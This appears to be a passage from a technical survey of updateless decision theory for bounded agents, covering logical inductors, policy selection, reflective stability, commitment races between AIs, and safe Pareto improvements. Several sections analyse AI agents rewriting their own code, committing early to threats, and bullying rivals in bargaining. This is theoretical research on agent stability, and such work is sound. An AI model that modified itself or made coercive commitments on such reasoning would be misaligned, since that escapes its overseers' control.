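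On Garrabrant's account, a limited agent that is updateless about logic has already replaced itself by choosing its program, just as a CDT agent would want to. This weakens the contrast between UDT and CDT. The early agent that chooses the program also needs a decision theory, and each theory leads to a different successor. If it follows CDT, the successor is son of CDT, which still gives in to retro blackmail.

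Garrabrant finds "son of X", the theory that X would choose as its successor, unsatisfying because it is hard to reason directly about what the successor will do. He also thinks that anyone with a good reason to like the successor would describe it without referring to X. A commenter replied that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and that if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. But X may deserve trust only after thinking for a long time, and it picks its successor early on.

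Another commenter wanted to avoid the problem by no longer requiring an agent's instances to use identical decision procedures. The instances may have different amounts of computing power, so they could share only a fixed set of values and cooperate as unrelated agents would. Dai asked how anyone knew that such cooperation was possible. In 2011 he had proposed an idea similar to Garrabrant's, called UDT2, and he saw a different difficulty with it, which is that someone has to decide how much computing time the early agent gets.

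### Logical inductors

Most attempts to make this precise use logical inductors, which Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor treats the probability of a mathematical statement as a price in a betting market. A ticket pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Trading programs buy and sell tickets while a theorem prover gradually settles which statements are true. The inductor sets its prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

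The usual standard for probabilities is that no set of bets should guarantee a loss. Demski and colleagues explain that this standard assumes the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. A limited agent can always lose to someone who has done more mathematics, so a logical inductor only has to avoid losses that are easy to inflict. In the long run, its probabilities become consistent, and it learns to trust its later probabilities more than its current ones. It also learns to give a distant digit of pi a 10% chance of being a 7, long before it can compute the digit. But these guarantees don't cover its early probabilities, which can be almost anything.

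### Choosing a policy early and acting later

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses an early stage of a logical inductor to choose a policy and a later stage to carry it out. Suppose the agent faces problem number *n* and has time to run the inductor for *n* stages. It first stops at a much earlier stage, *m* = *f*(*n*), where *f* might be the logarithm, and picks

$$\mathrm{best}_n = \underset{\rho \in R_n}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}_m\left(U(x) \mid f(x) = m \,\wedge\, \mathrm{policy}(x) = \rho\right)$$

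*Rₙ* is a list of policies, each of which is a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor to stage *n* and feeds the resulting prices, *Pₙ*, to the policy it chose:

$$A(n) = \mathrm{policy}_n(P_n)$$

The early stage may not yet have prices for statements about a number as large as *n*, so it estimates the utility *U*(*x*) for an unspecified problem *x* that would have the same early stage.

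On rare occasions that the early stage can't predict, the agent picks a policy at random instead of the one it rates highest. Otherwise it might wrongly believe that a good policy would be a disaster and never correct the mistake by trying it. The list of policies also has to grow slowly. If the agent compares too many policies at once, the one with the highest estimate will usually be overrated. If the list grows slowly enough, a trading program could profit by betting against all the policies near the top, which would correct their prices. Demski expects some rate of growth to work but hasn't calculated it.

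The algorithm pays in the logical mugging as long as the early stage can't compute the digit. It also leaves box A behind in Agent Simulates Predictor. This requires *f*(*n*) to be small enough for the predictor to simulate the choice of policy, though not everything the agent does afterwards. If the predictor fills box B for any agent that is at least 95% likely to leave A behind, the best policy is to take both boxes in just under 5% of cases, which adds nearly $50 on average when A contains $1,000.

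Demski nevertheless calls the method a "dirty trick", because it works only if someone has chosen *f* well. Suppose *n* is one million, the inductor needs 200 stages to learn Omega's rules, and it can compute the digit by stage 500. If *f* is the natural logarithm, the agent chooses its policy at about stage 14. It might then estimate that being willing to pay raises the chance of Omega's reward by only five percentage points. It would value paying at 0.5 × $100 × 0.05 − 0.5 × $10 = −$2.50 and refuse. If *f* is the square root, the agent chooses at stage 1,000. By then it knows that the digit is even, so it values paying at −$10 and refuses.

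The agent reliably pays only if it makes its choice between stages 200 and 500. If the inductor could compute the digit by stage 100, before it understood the rules, no choice of *f* would be safe. The agent could try to avoid this problem with a policy that consults its later beliefs about Omega's rules, but it would have to recognize at the early stage that this policy was better.

A function that grows more slowly lets the agent pay in muggings that depend on easier digits, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies in general. Demski considers this a real trade-off. An agent that ignores easier mathematics has to take wilder possibilities seriously.

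In some problems, the agent knows too much almost from the start. Suppose its creator runs it only if the creator predicts that it will plant flowers. Planting flowers is bad for the agent but better than never existing. The agent can see this benefit only if it chooses its policy before concluding that it exists. It may be unable to do this if it starts with facts about itself or data from its senses.

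### Attempts to choose the stopping point

Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier stage, *f*(*f*(*n*)), could decide how to use stage *f*(*n*). In the logarithm example, that would be about stage 3. Demski thought it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. Soto replied that he and Demski had tried using several stages in their work on logical updatelessness. Each extra stage makes the agent less likely to learn something harmful before it chooses, but also gives more power to a very early and possibly silly stage. Soto believes no general method can avoid this trade-off, because an agent would already have to know which information to use.

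Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for muggings at the start and immediately decide how to respond to any it finds. Demski answered that the inductor's first prices wouldn't be good enough for the agent to recognize a mugging or work out how to respond.

No choice of *f* seems to fix another problem, called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 5 if it stays put and 10 if it crosses a bridge, but if it crosses during one of its random trials, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski expects the agent to stop crossing, even though crossing at any other time is safe.

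Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only in a random trial, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can therefore prove that if there is a proof that crossing leads to 0, then crossing does lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing leads to 0. Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays the problem, because *f*(*n*) keeps growing and the early stage eventually finds the proof.

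Demski had not checked this argument in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial money favoured crossing. Demski replied that this trader would probably be ruined once the theorem prover showed that crossing was bad, but he agreed that someone should check.

Demski also considers whether an agent that uses policy selection would want to replace itself. He assumes that the agent chooses one policy for a whole series of decisions, and he ignores edits that only make its code faster or that Omega rewards for their own sake. If the agent preferred another program that ran about as fast, it could look up the inductor's prediction of what that program would do and do the same, so it would gain nothing by becoming that program. Demski thinks this could probably be made into a theorem, but he hasn't proved one.

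Such a theorem would have the same main weakness as the one for UDT 1.1. The agent would be stable because it had fixed its policy in advance, and it could not keep thinking about which policy to use. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about this and still not want to replace itself, but he doubts that policy selection will lead to one.

### Assigning probabilities to one's own later beliefs

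An agent that learns by calculating has to treat its own later belief states as observations, but the full descriptions of those states are too long for it to assign them probabilities. Suppose the inductor will later have prices for 1,000 statements, each price rounded to a whole percentage. A full description of that state has to list all 1,000 statements with their prices, so it can't be one of them, and the inductor won't have a price for it even then. There are also about 10²⁰⁰⁴ possible combinations of prices.

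One way around this is to ignore most of the later state. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that an agent could gain a lot from policies that respond to only a few important beliefs. In the logical mugging, the policy might need to know only the later probability that the digit is even. But it is unclear how a weak early agent would know which beliefs will be important.

Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction instead extends the inductor's beliefs to these oversized statements. Demski and colleagues describe the construction in an appendix. It starts with an ordinary logical inductor that already obeys the basic laws of probability for simple combinations of statements. Let *Qₙ* be this inductor's complete price list on day *n*, and let *L* be one form the list might take, with *L*[φ] as its price for statement φ. The new inductor, *P*, keeps the old prices, rounded so that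 only finitely many lists are possible. Its beliefs about future price lists must satisfy

$$P_n(\varphi \mid Q_m = L) = L[\varphi] \quad \text{for } m > n$$

$$P_{n-1}(\varphi) = \sum_{L} P_{n-1}(Q_n = L)\, L[\varphi]$$

Under the first condition, an agent that learns a future price list adopts it. If it learns several lists, it adopts the latest. Under the second condition, today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by how likely each list is. Suppose φ has a probability of 60% today, and tomorrow's list will put it at either 80% or 40%. The agent must then give each list a 50% chance, since 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%.

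When tomorrow's list arrives, the agent can treat it as an observation and do an ordinary Bayesian update. This gives the logical mugging the same structure as the coin version. An agent might give a 50% chance each to a list on which the digit is certainly even and one on which it is certainly odd. By today's beliefs, a policy of paying after the "even" list is worth $45.

But the conditions also allow an agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. The average is then correct even though the agent doesn't expect to learn anything. In the mugging, such an agent would give zero probability to finding out that the digit is even, so it couldn't work out the value of paying in response. An ordinary logical inductor does learn that its prices change, but Eisenstat's conditions don't ensure that this knowledge extends to the oversized statements. Demski and colleagues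 therefore regard the construction as incomplete.

Even with sensible probabilities for its later states, the agent would need to predict what happens if it takes a certain action in one of them. To help with this, Soto proposed a condition called universal instantiation: to the extent that an agent believes a claim about every case, it should believe it about each particular case, however long the description of that case. For example, if the agent believes that Omega rewards every agent that would pay, it should also believe that Omega would reward the agent it would be in some enormous later belief state, if that agent would pay.

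Soto and Demski's 2023 version of UDT also relied on an inductor's beliefs meeting extra conditions. It didn't lead to a tiling theorem, and it is still only a conjecture that the newer conditions will lead to one.

### Updating without losing track of other branches

In the forum series *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tries to approximate UDT without choosing a complete policy in advance. An agent with two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps has to act in 1,023 situations, so the number of possible policies has 308 digits. If the environment can respond completely differently to each policy, the agent has no hope of learning how the environment works.

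Diffractor therefore assumes that a small change in the probability of one action has a proportional effect on the probabilities of observations elsewhere. Describing how every situation affects every other then takes about 2 × 2²⁰, or two million, numbers. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* reduces this to about 2 × 2¹⁰, or two thousand, by tracking only how each later situation affects the agent's current probabilities and expected utility. Similarly, a person can judge that a habit of keeping secrets benefits them overall without working out exactly when it does. But the number still doubles with every step and reaches two billion after thirty steps. Diffractor would like to group similar situations together but doesn't know a principled way to do it.

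This simplification draws on an updating rule in Vanessa Kosoy's theory. After an observation, the agent keeps track of how likely that observation was and how much expected utility comes from the branches where it doesn't occur. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads would still count the expected $50 it gets from tails by being willing to pay on heads. It subtracts 0.5 × $10 for paying on heads and gets $45, as it did before the flip. Kosoy's agents plan for the worst case in a set of environments, which is how the theory represents predictors that respond to a policy. They can update this way without conflicting with their earlier selves.

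Diffractor also asks when an agent should leave a decision to its later self. Let *F*(*a*) be the value that the later self will assign to action *a*. Averaged over what the agent now expects to learn,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a} F(a)\right] \;\ge\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\left[F(a)\right]$$

For example, suppose a safe action is worth 6 and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. An agent that decides now should take the safe action and get 6. If it waits until it knows which value the risky action has, it can take the risky action when that is worth 10 and the safe one otherwise, for an average of 8.

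The right-hand side equals the value of deciding now only if the agent expects its later estimates to be right on average. Diffractor thinks logical inductors will come to prefer waiting under certain assumptions, of which the most doubtful is

$$\text{value of deciding now on } a \;\le\; \text{expected later estimate of } a \text{ after waiting}$$

Reflective stability fails if the agent expects its later self to misjudge actions in a predictable way. It also fails if someone can see a commitment the agent makes now but can't predict what it will decide after more thought. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, an agent that waits to find out what the predictor did loses the $1,000,000.

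The algorithm therefore counts four things when it evaluates an action: the action's effects on the future, its effects on earlier events through prediction, its effects on other branches, and a correction for cases where the earlier self expected the later one to undervalue a commitment. The agent uses its current beliefs to evaluate effects on the future. It evaluates effects on another branch using the beliefs of its most recent self that didn't yet know which branch it would be in, because that was the best-informed self that could still have made a commitment.

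These earlier beliefs don't completely bind the agent. If the effects on its own branch turn out to be far more important than its earlier self expected, they can outweigh the effects elsewhere. Someone who made a promise in order to save a life might break it if doing so would save the world. Such an agent would normally pay Omega, but might refuse if it learned after the flip that it needed the $10 to survive.

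Diffractor reports a proof that, whatever program the agent currently uses to respond to a given history, mixing in a small amount of UDT1.01 does at least as well as mixing in the same amount of any other algorithm. The proof relies on assumptions that Diffractor calls concerningly strong. It also covers only small changes, so it does not show that an agent using UDT1.01 would never replace it completely. In the game with the red and green buttons, an agent that expects to press red both times gains nothing by slightly raising the chance of green on one press. Like a UDT 1.0 agent, it would do better with a rewrite that changed both presses at once.

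Diffractor has not managed to combine the algorithm with a logical inductor, although the fifth post describes how to use one to get sensible beliefs about exponentially many possibilities. Only five of the ten planned posts were on the series page in December 2025, and the algorithm was due in the eighth.

### Reasons a limited agent might abandon UDT

A UDT 1.1 agent that has to pay for its own computing can do better by turning itself into an updateful one. Suppose that in Diffractor's ten-step example, working out what to do in one situation costs 10 cents of computing time. Planning for all 1,023 situations costs $102.30, while working out a response only in the ten situations that arise costs $1. If the agent expects a single counterfactual mugging, worth $45, full planning isn't worth the expense.

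The agent would do better still by becoming one that updates on almost everything but has a special rule to pay Omega. This successor would cost little more than $1 to run and would keep the expected $45. So high computing costs are a reason to give up complete planning, but not necessarily the benefits of being updateless. UDT 1.0 also avoids much of the computation because it works out a response only when it needs one, although it still has to consider how each response affects other branches.

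The theorems exclude this reason for changing, because Policy Fairness leaves out how much computing a policy takes. The program in the example that needs less computing behaves differently in some situations, so an agent that switched to it would have replaced its decision theory. It seems harmless to count an agent as stable only if the edit leaves all its choices the same. Nobody appears to have proved how heavy the computing burden has to be before an agent makes such a replacement, or what the best successor would look like.

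Permanent changes are a separate difficulty, because an agent never sees all their results. Suppose one edit earns the agent an extra dollar every day forever, while another does so for 1,000 days and then ruins the agent. After 999 days, the two edits have produced the same results. The agent could act for a while as if it had made an edit, but this would also show it only some of the results, so its opinion of the edit will always depend partly on what it believed at the start.

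This doesn't show that a learning agent would want to edit itself, since such an agent can't learn whether a permanent edit is good or bad. Demski and colleagues offer the point as an intuition, not as a proof that tiling is impossible. The problem is also smaller for an agent that cares less about the distant future. If each day counts 1% less than the day before, everything after day 1,000 makes up about 0.004% of the total weight, so the agent could learn nearly everything it needs to know from a limited trial, provided the eventual loss isn't too large.

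Poor early beliefs are a more serious threat, though they don't always make an agent unstable. Suppose an agent decides at stage 14 to refuse Omega because it misunderstands the rules. The choice is bad, but the agent may not want to change its policy as long as it keeps judging by its stage-14 beliefs. It would later see the mistake, but if it is completely updateless about mathematics, it would not act on that insight.

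The same beliefs can also lead an agent to replace itself. The agent might expect a reward for rewriting its code, which would violate Policy Fairness. Or it might underestimate how well its later self will choose, and so prefer to force a response, as in the case where Faith in Joint Argmax failed. If the agent chooses its successor early, its inductor may not yet have learned to trust its later beliefs.

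An agent that recognized how poor its beliefs were could choose a successor that keeps thinking before it settles on a policy. But it would need reasonably good beliefs about its own later reasoning to see the value of this, and it might already have committed to something worse.

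## When to commit

A limited agent has to decide how long to think before it chooses a policy. Timing can also be a problem for an agent with unlimited computing power if it begins updateful. Such an agent has reason to make itself updateless, but whatever it believes when it does so becomes its permanent prior, so its later behaviour depends on when it makes the change.

### One agent, three possible dates

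Suppose Omega runs two counterfactual muggings with separate fair coins, each with the usual $10 payment and $100 reward. It flips coin A on Monday and coin B on Wednesday, and the agent sees both land heads. On Friday Omega asks for $10 for each coin. The agent has known about both muggings since Sunday, but it can't edit its own code until Tuesday. On Tuesday it switches to UDT 1.1 and keeps that day's beliefs as its prior.

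On Tuesday, the agent was certain that coin A had landed heads. By those beliefs, being willing to pay for A costs $10 and gains nothing, so the agent refuses on Friday. It still gave coin B a 50% chance of landing tails on Tuesday, so being willing to pay for B was worth an expected $45, and the agent pays. By Friday it knows both results equally well, and it treats the coins differently only because it saw A before the change and B after it.

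If the agent had switched on Sunday, it would pay for both coins, and if it had waited until Thursday, it would pay for neither. The value of each policy depends on the day the agent judges it:

| Policy on Friday | Result of switching on | Judged on Sunday | Judged on Tuesday | Judged on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for both | Sunday | $90 | $35 | −$20 |
| Pay for B only | Tuesday | $45 | $45 | −$10 |
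| Pay for neither | Thursday | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On Sunday the agent would pay up to $45 to edit its code that day instead of on Tuesday. On Tuesday it could still adopt Sunday's beliefs as its prior, but it doesn't, because by then that looks $10 worse than keeping Tuesday's.

A commenter on Garrabrant's account of successors saw the same defect in son of CDT, which ignores any counterfactual that doesn't lie in the future of the change. For an agent that switches on Tuesday, tails on coin A is such a counterfactual. The commenter concluded that it isn't enough for an agent to preserve its existing values when it changes itself. Those values would have to cover such counterfactuals from the start, and the commenter didn't know how to formulate them.

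Reflective stability doesn't favour any of the three dates. The theorem for UDT 1.1 holds for any prior that satisfies Policy Fairness, so whichever day the agent switches, it has no reason to change again. The earliest possible date isn't clearly the right choice, because an agent's first beliefs may be very poor and may already include facts its builder knew. If someone built the agent on Tuesday after watching coin A land, the agent might never have been uncertain about A.

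Acting on the commitments one would have made in the past removes the need for an actual date in some cases, but not all. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* applies this rule to a person dying of thirst in a desert. Omega will drive them to the city only if it predicts that they will pay $1,000 on arrival. Paying brings them nothing once they reach the cash machine, but they pay because they would have committed to it earlier. The rule needs no date here because they would have made the commitment at any time before the rescue. With coin A, the agent would have committed to paying if it had decided on Sunday, but not if it had decided on Tuesday, so the rule still needs a date.

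The date also affects what it means to call a theory stable. Philosophers distinguish sophisticated choosers, who predict their own later choices and plan around them, from resolute choosers, who can commit to a plan and carry it out. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto calls a theory dynamically stable if it always acts as its resolute version would. A sophisticated chooser that foresees on Sunday that it will refuse to pay on Friday never plans to pay, so it never abandons a plan. Dai replied that such a chooser would still rewrite itself to pay if it could. The agent that switches on Tuesday meets Soto's standard if we compare it with an agent that has been resolute since Tuesday, but not if we compare it with one that has been resolute since Sunday.

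### Commitment races

An early commitment can also change what other agents do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken that, leaving aside one extra option, has these payoffs:

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If Alice binds herself to daring and Bob finds out before he chooses, he can get −9 by daring or 1 by swerving. He swerves, and Alice gets 5. If Bob binds himself first, he gets the 5. If both bind themselves without knowing the other has, they crash and each gets −9, the worst outcome in the game.

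Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that some agents would want to commit as early as possible, and so before they had thought enough. He calls these agents consequentialists, in the narrow sense that they choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He describes them as bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and also as cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough.

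Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability *b* that Bob has already committed blind. If he hasn't, he will see her commitment and swerve. Suppose also that they would both swerve if neither committed. Then

$$\text{commit now: } 5(1-b) - 9b = 5 - 14b \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } 3(1-b) + b = 3 - 2b$$

Committing is better whenever *b* is below 1/6. If Alice and Bob each put the other's chance of committing at 10%, each expects 3.6 from committing and 2.8 from waiting, so both commit and crash.

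Kokotajlo stresses that an agent commits "first" if it does so before learning about the other's commitment, regardless of clock time. Learning includes working out what the other agent will do, so an agent can lose the chance to commit first just by thinking about its opponent. This matters most in acausal bargaining, where agents reason about each other without communicating. Other agents may be basing their decisions on predictions of the agent's own thoughts, which makes bluffing impossible. Kokotajlo describes going updateless as making many commitments at once, so he expects consequentialists to want to do it as soon as they can. Partly in response to this pressure to commit early, Macé and colleagues asked what an agent should do if it committed before it had thought of some important possibility.

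Agents can also commit too early when they are trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. For example, suppose the two AIs, Alice and Bob, are dividing $100 and Bob has no use for more than $50. Nash's rule maximizes the product of their gains, so it gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each of them two thirds of their maximum, which is about $67 for Alice and $33 for Bob. If Alice is committed to that rule and Bob to Nash's, they demand about $117 in total, and each treats the other as a bully.

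Agents that can verify each other's commitments may still make incompatible ones if verification takes time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand.

One objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would weigh it against the benefit of committing early, which pushes them to commit sooner than would otherwise be best. They would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each gains by not waiting. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that an AI could make a lasting commitment much more easily than people can, simply by altering its code. Kokotajlo resolved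 to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself. He thinks commitment races might be a big problem.

### Dai's race between builders

Dai sees a similar race among people who build updateless agents. An agent that follows his UDT2 may choose a bad program if it thinks too briefly, but if it thinks too long, it may work out what other agents have committed to and adapt to them.

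Each builder therefore has an incentive to allow less thinking time than would otherwise be best. The agent then commits sooner, and other agents may work out its commitment and adapt to it. Suppose two builders each start by allowing their agent 100 stages of thought. In Chicken, the agent that thinks for less time gets 5 and the other gets 1. If they think for equally long, each gets 3. Suppose also that every ten stages cut from an agent's thinking lower its payoff by 0.15 through worse decisions elsewhere.

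When the agents are tied, a builder who cuts ten stages gains 2 and loses 0.15, so each builder keeps undercutting the other until neither agent thinks at all. Both then get 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, half of what they got at the start. Neither builder gains by being the only one to restore all 100 stages, because that agent would get only 1. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that agents don't crash when they commit at the same time. Dai wanted to avoid such an arms race but didn't know how.

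### Why UDT doesn't solve the coordination problem

Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that UDT has no general tools for coordinating with other agents. It does well against updateful opponents that know its policy, because it can commit to daring or to ignoring bullies and leave its opponents to adapt. But two UDT agents can't both have this advantage. Each wants at least the option of moving first and wants to know how the other will respond to its policy. If they also refuse to use what they learn about each other until they have chosen their policies, they are in "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

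Choosing early also makes the decision harder. In Chicken, a driver has only two actions, but four policies for responding to the other driver's action, 16 ways to respond to the other driver's choice among those four policies, and 65,536 ways to respond to the other driver's choice among those 16. An agent that tries to get ahead of its opponent this way must consider more options in less time. It must also stay simple enough for the opponent to predict, or its commitment won't influence the opponent.

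Updateful agents also have to guess what others will do, but they can use past experience. In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own), they play the game repeatedly, in reality or in imagination. Demski thinks agents need some such learning to find out which equilibrium they are in. Learning doesn't guarantee a good result, because repeated games have many equilibria and some are very bad. But a UDT agent that chooses its policy before learning anything has even less to base its guess on.

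Some people had hoped that UDT agents could cooperate by proving things about each other. FairBot, for example, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Demski points out that FairBot's reasoning can be read as a repeated game in which a statement counts as proved as long as it has held in every earlier round. FairBot then cooperates from the first round until its opponent defects, and never cooperates again. On this reading, even an agent that works entirely by proof uses a simple kind of learning.

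He also compares UDT to moral theories in which people choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in society. An agent can coordinate with its other possible selves this way because they share a prior. Separate agents usually have similar beliefs because they have learned about the same world for a long time. But if they set aside what they have learned, they have no reason to expect their priors to match.

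A commenter defended UDT by arguing that it should swerve for a driver who was always going to dare, but crash into one who became reckless in order to exploit it, because that policy removes the reason to become reckless. The commenter proposed a version of UDT that uses proofs and swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. Another participant asked what a human should do against a version of this agent that was powerful enough to simulate them. The human should dare, because the agent would foresee this and swerve. The commenter conceded the point. The human gets 5 and the more powerful agent gets 1, because the agent treats what it has proved about the human as a fixed fact. It would have to be logically updateless to resist.

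### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto attributes to Yudkowsky the view that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to coordinate and stay out of commitment races. Yudkowsky's illustration is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. As the responder, Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair. If the proposer demands $6, Yudkowsky accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than $5 and would do better to ask for half. Committing to a demand in advance doesn't help the proposer, because Yudkowsky's response depends only on the size of the demand.

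The same idea works in Chicken. If Bob has committed to daring, Alice can dare with probability *q*, which leaves him with 5 − 14*q* on average. With *q* just above 1/7, he averages less than the 3 he would get if both swerved. Alice expects about −0.43 instead of the 1 she would get by swerving. An updateless agent could accept this loss if its prior gave enough weight to opponents that would be deterred.

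This policy also makes disagreements about fairness less costly. If the proposer sincerely believes $6 is a fair share and won't ask for less, the deal fails about one time in six, and the two players together lose about $1.67 on average instead of always getting nothing.

Soto objects that agents may start with different beliefs about fairness and about how others will respond. Bob could commit to punishing Alice for having the wrong standard of fairness, for the same reason that she punishes him for demanding too much. Soto also doubts that greater intelligence solves the problem, because smarter agents can find better ways to take a little more than their share as well as better ways to cooperate. Similarly, getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself.

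Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these cases well, but he wasn't confident that the AIs people build would be like that. Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a decision theory. Yudkowsky acknowledged a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only described properties a solution should have.

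A more optimistic post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), originally relied on agents not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the method could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

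### Commitments that leave room for renegotiation

Agents could also make commitments that stay open to revision. One proposal adds a mandatory delay before commitments become binding, after which each party confirms or withdraws its own in light of what the others have done. If Alice and Bob have both announced that they will dare, each learns of the other's announcement before the crash. They still have to settle who backs down, and the proposal acknowledges that the delay creates new races.

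*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of playing. If both players could do better than the default outcome, and both programs name the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they play their defaults. In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own side's favourite, there is no meeting and both sides get 0. Programs that renegotiate can agree on slot 3 instead.

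A player can be willing to renegotiate without giving up its original demand. It does better if the other program will also renegotiate, and otherwise gets what its default would have got. This assumes that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues make a similar assumption and let programs list several acceptable outcomes, depending on the other program's code. They show that each player can then be sure of at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no one can do better without someone else doing worse.

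In Chicken, this lowest payoff is 1, so if Alice and Bob can randomize jointly, a crash in which each would have lost 9 leaves each with 1. But this also removes the danger of committing to dare. If Bob dares, Alice now gets 1 whether she dares or swerves, and if he swerves, she gets 5 by daring and 3 by swerving. Both may therefore dare every time and get 1 each, rather than the 3 each they would get if both swerved.

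Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method doesn't change the incentives. It is one of the agreements called safe Pareto improvements, which make everyone at least as well off however they would otherwise have played. These are useful because players may disagree about what would happen without an agreement. If Alice and Bob each expect the other to swerve, each expects a payoff of 5, and neither will accept a coin flip to decide who swerves, because it is worth only 3.

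In their full example, Bob has an extra option, conceding, which gives Alice 8 and himself 0 whatever she does. He would never choose this voluntarily, because swerving is always better for him. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, reveal them together, and then act according to a fixed rule. If Alice's slip says "dare" and Bob's says "swerve", she dares, he concedes and she pays him 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both slips say "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each. The rule turns every original payoff *v* into

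$$0.5\,v + 2.5$$

so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 and 5 stays 5. Nobody does worse than before, and the strategic situation is the same. If Alice commits to writing "dare", she expects 5 − 7*b*, and if she waits, she expects 4 − *b*. Committing is still better whenever *b* is below 1/6. The agreement therefore doesn't stop the race, but it makes a collision much cheaper. It also avoids Demski's difficulty with mismatched priors, because both sides can accept it whatever each believes the other will do.

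Such agreements aren't always available or easy to find. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) consider commitments that others can verify only afterwards. In some of the settings they study, determining whether a safe improvement exists is computationally hard. DiGiovanni also warns that AIs or their overseers may already have locked in commitments that rule out such an agreement.

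### Whether a race makes UDT unstable

An agent that loses a commitment race badly can still be reflectively stable, like the one that keeps refusing Omega because of Lizard World. Suppose Alice is a UDT 1.1 agent whose prior gives Bob a 10% chance of committing blind, so she commits. If she then learns that Bob has also committed, she can foresee the crash. But as long as Bob responds only to what she would do, Policy Fairness holds and she has no wish to change her decision theory. Soto thinks the likelihood of such failures is a reason to doubt that agents should be updateless, though he shares the intuition that a policy should look best in advance.

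A race to commit first makes an agent unstable if its theory includes a fixed rule for when to choose a policy. Suppose a limited agent plans to think for 300 stages, but realizes at stage 200 that a rival will commit at stage 250. It may then prefer to rewrite the rule and commit immediately. An updateful agent that plans to become updateless next week has the same kind of reason to do it today. UDT2 can instead decide as it goes how long to think, but in a race it may stop almost at once.

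A fully updateless agent can also want to change if its rivals can see its edits but can't follow its reasoning. Suppose Alice would decide to dare after long thought, but Bob can't predict this. If he dares with probability 1/6, her expected payoff is 5 × 5/6 − 9 × 1/6, or about 2.67. If she instead edits her code in a way he can check, he swerves and she gets 5. She dares in both cases but expects about 2.33 more if she makes the edit, so Policy Fairness fails and she strictly prefers to modify herself.
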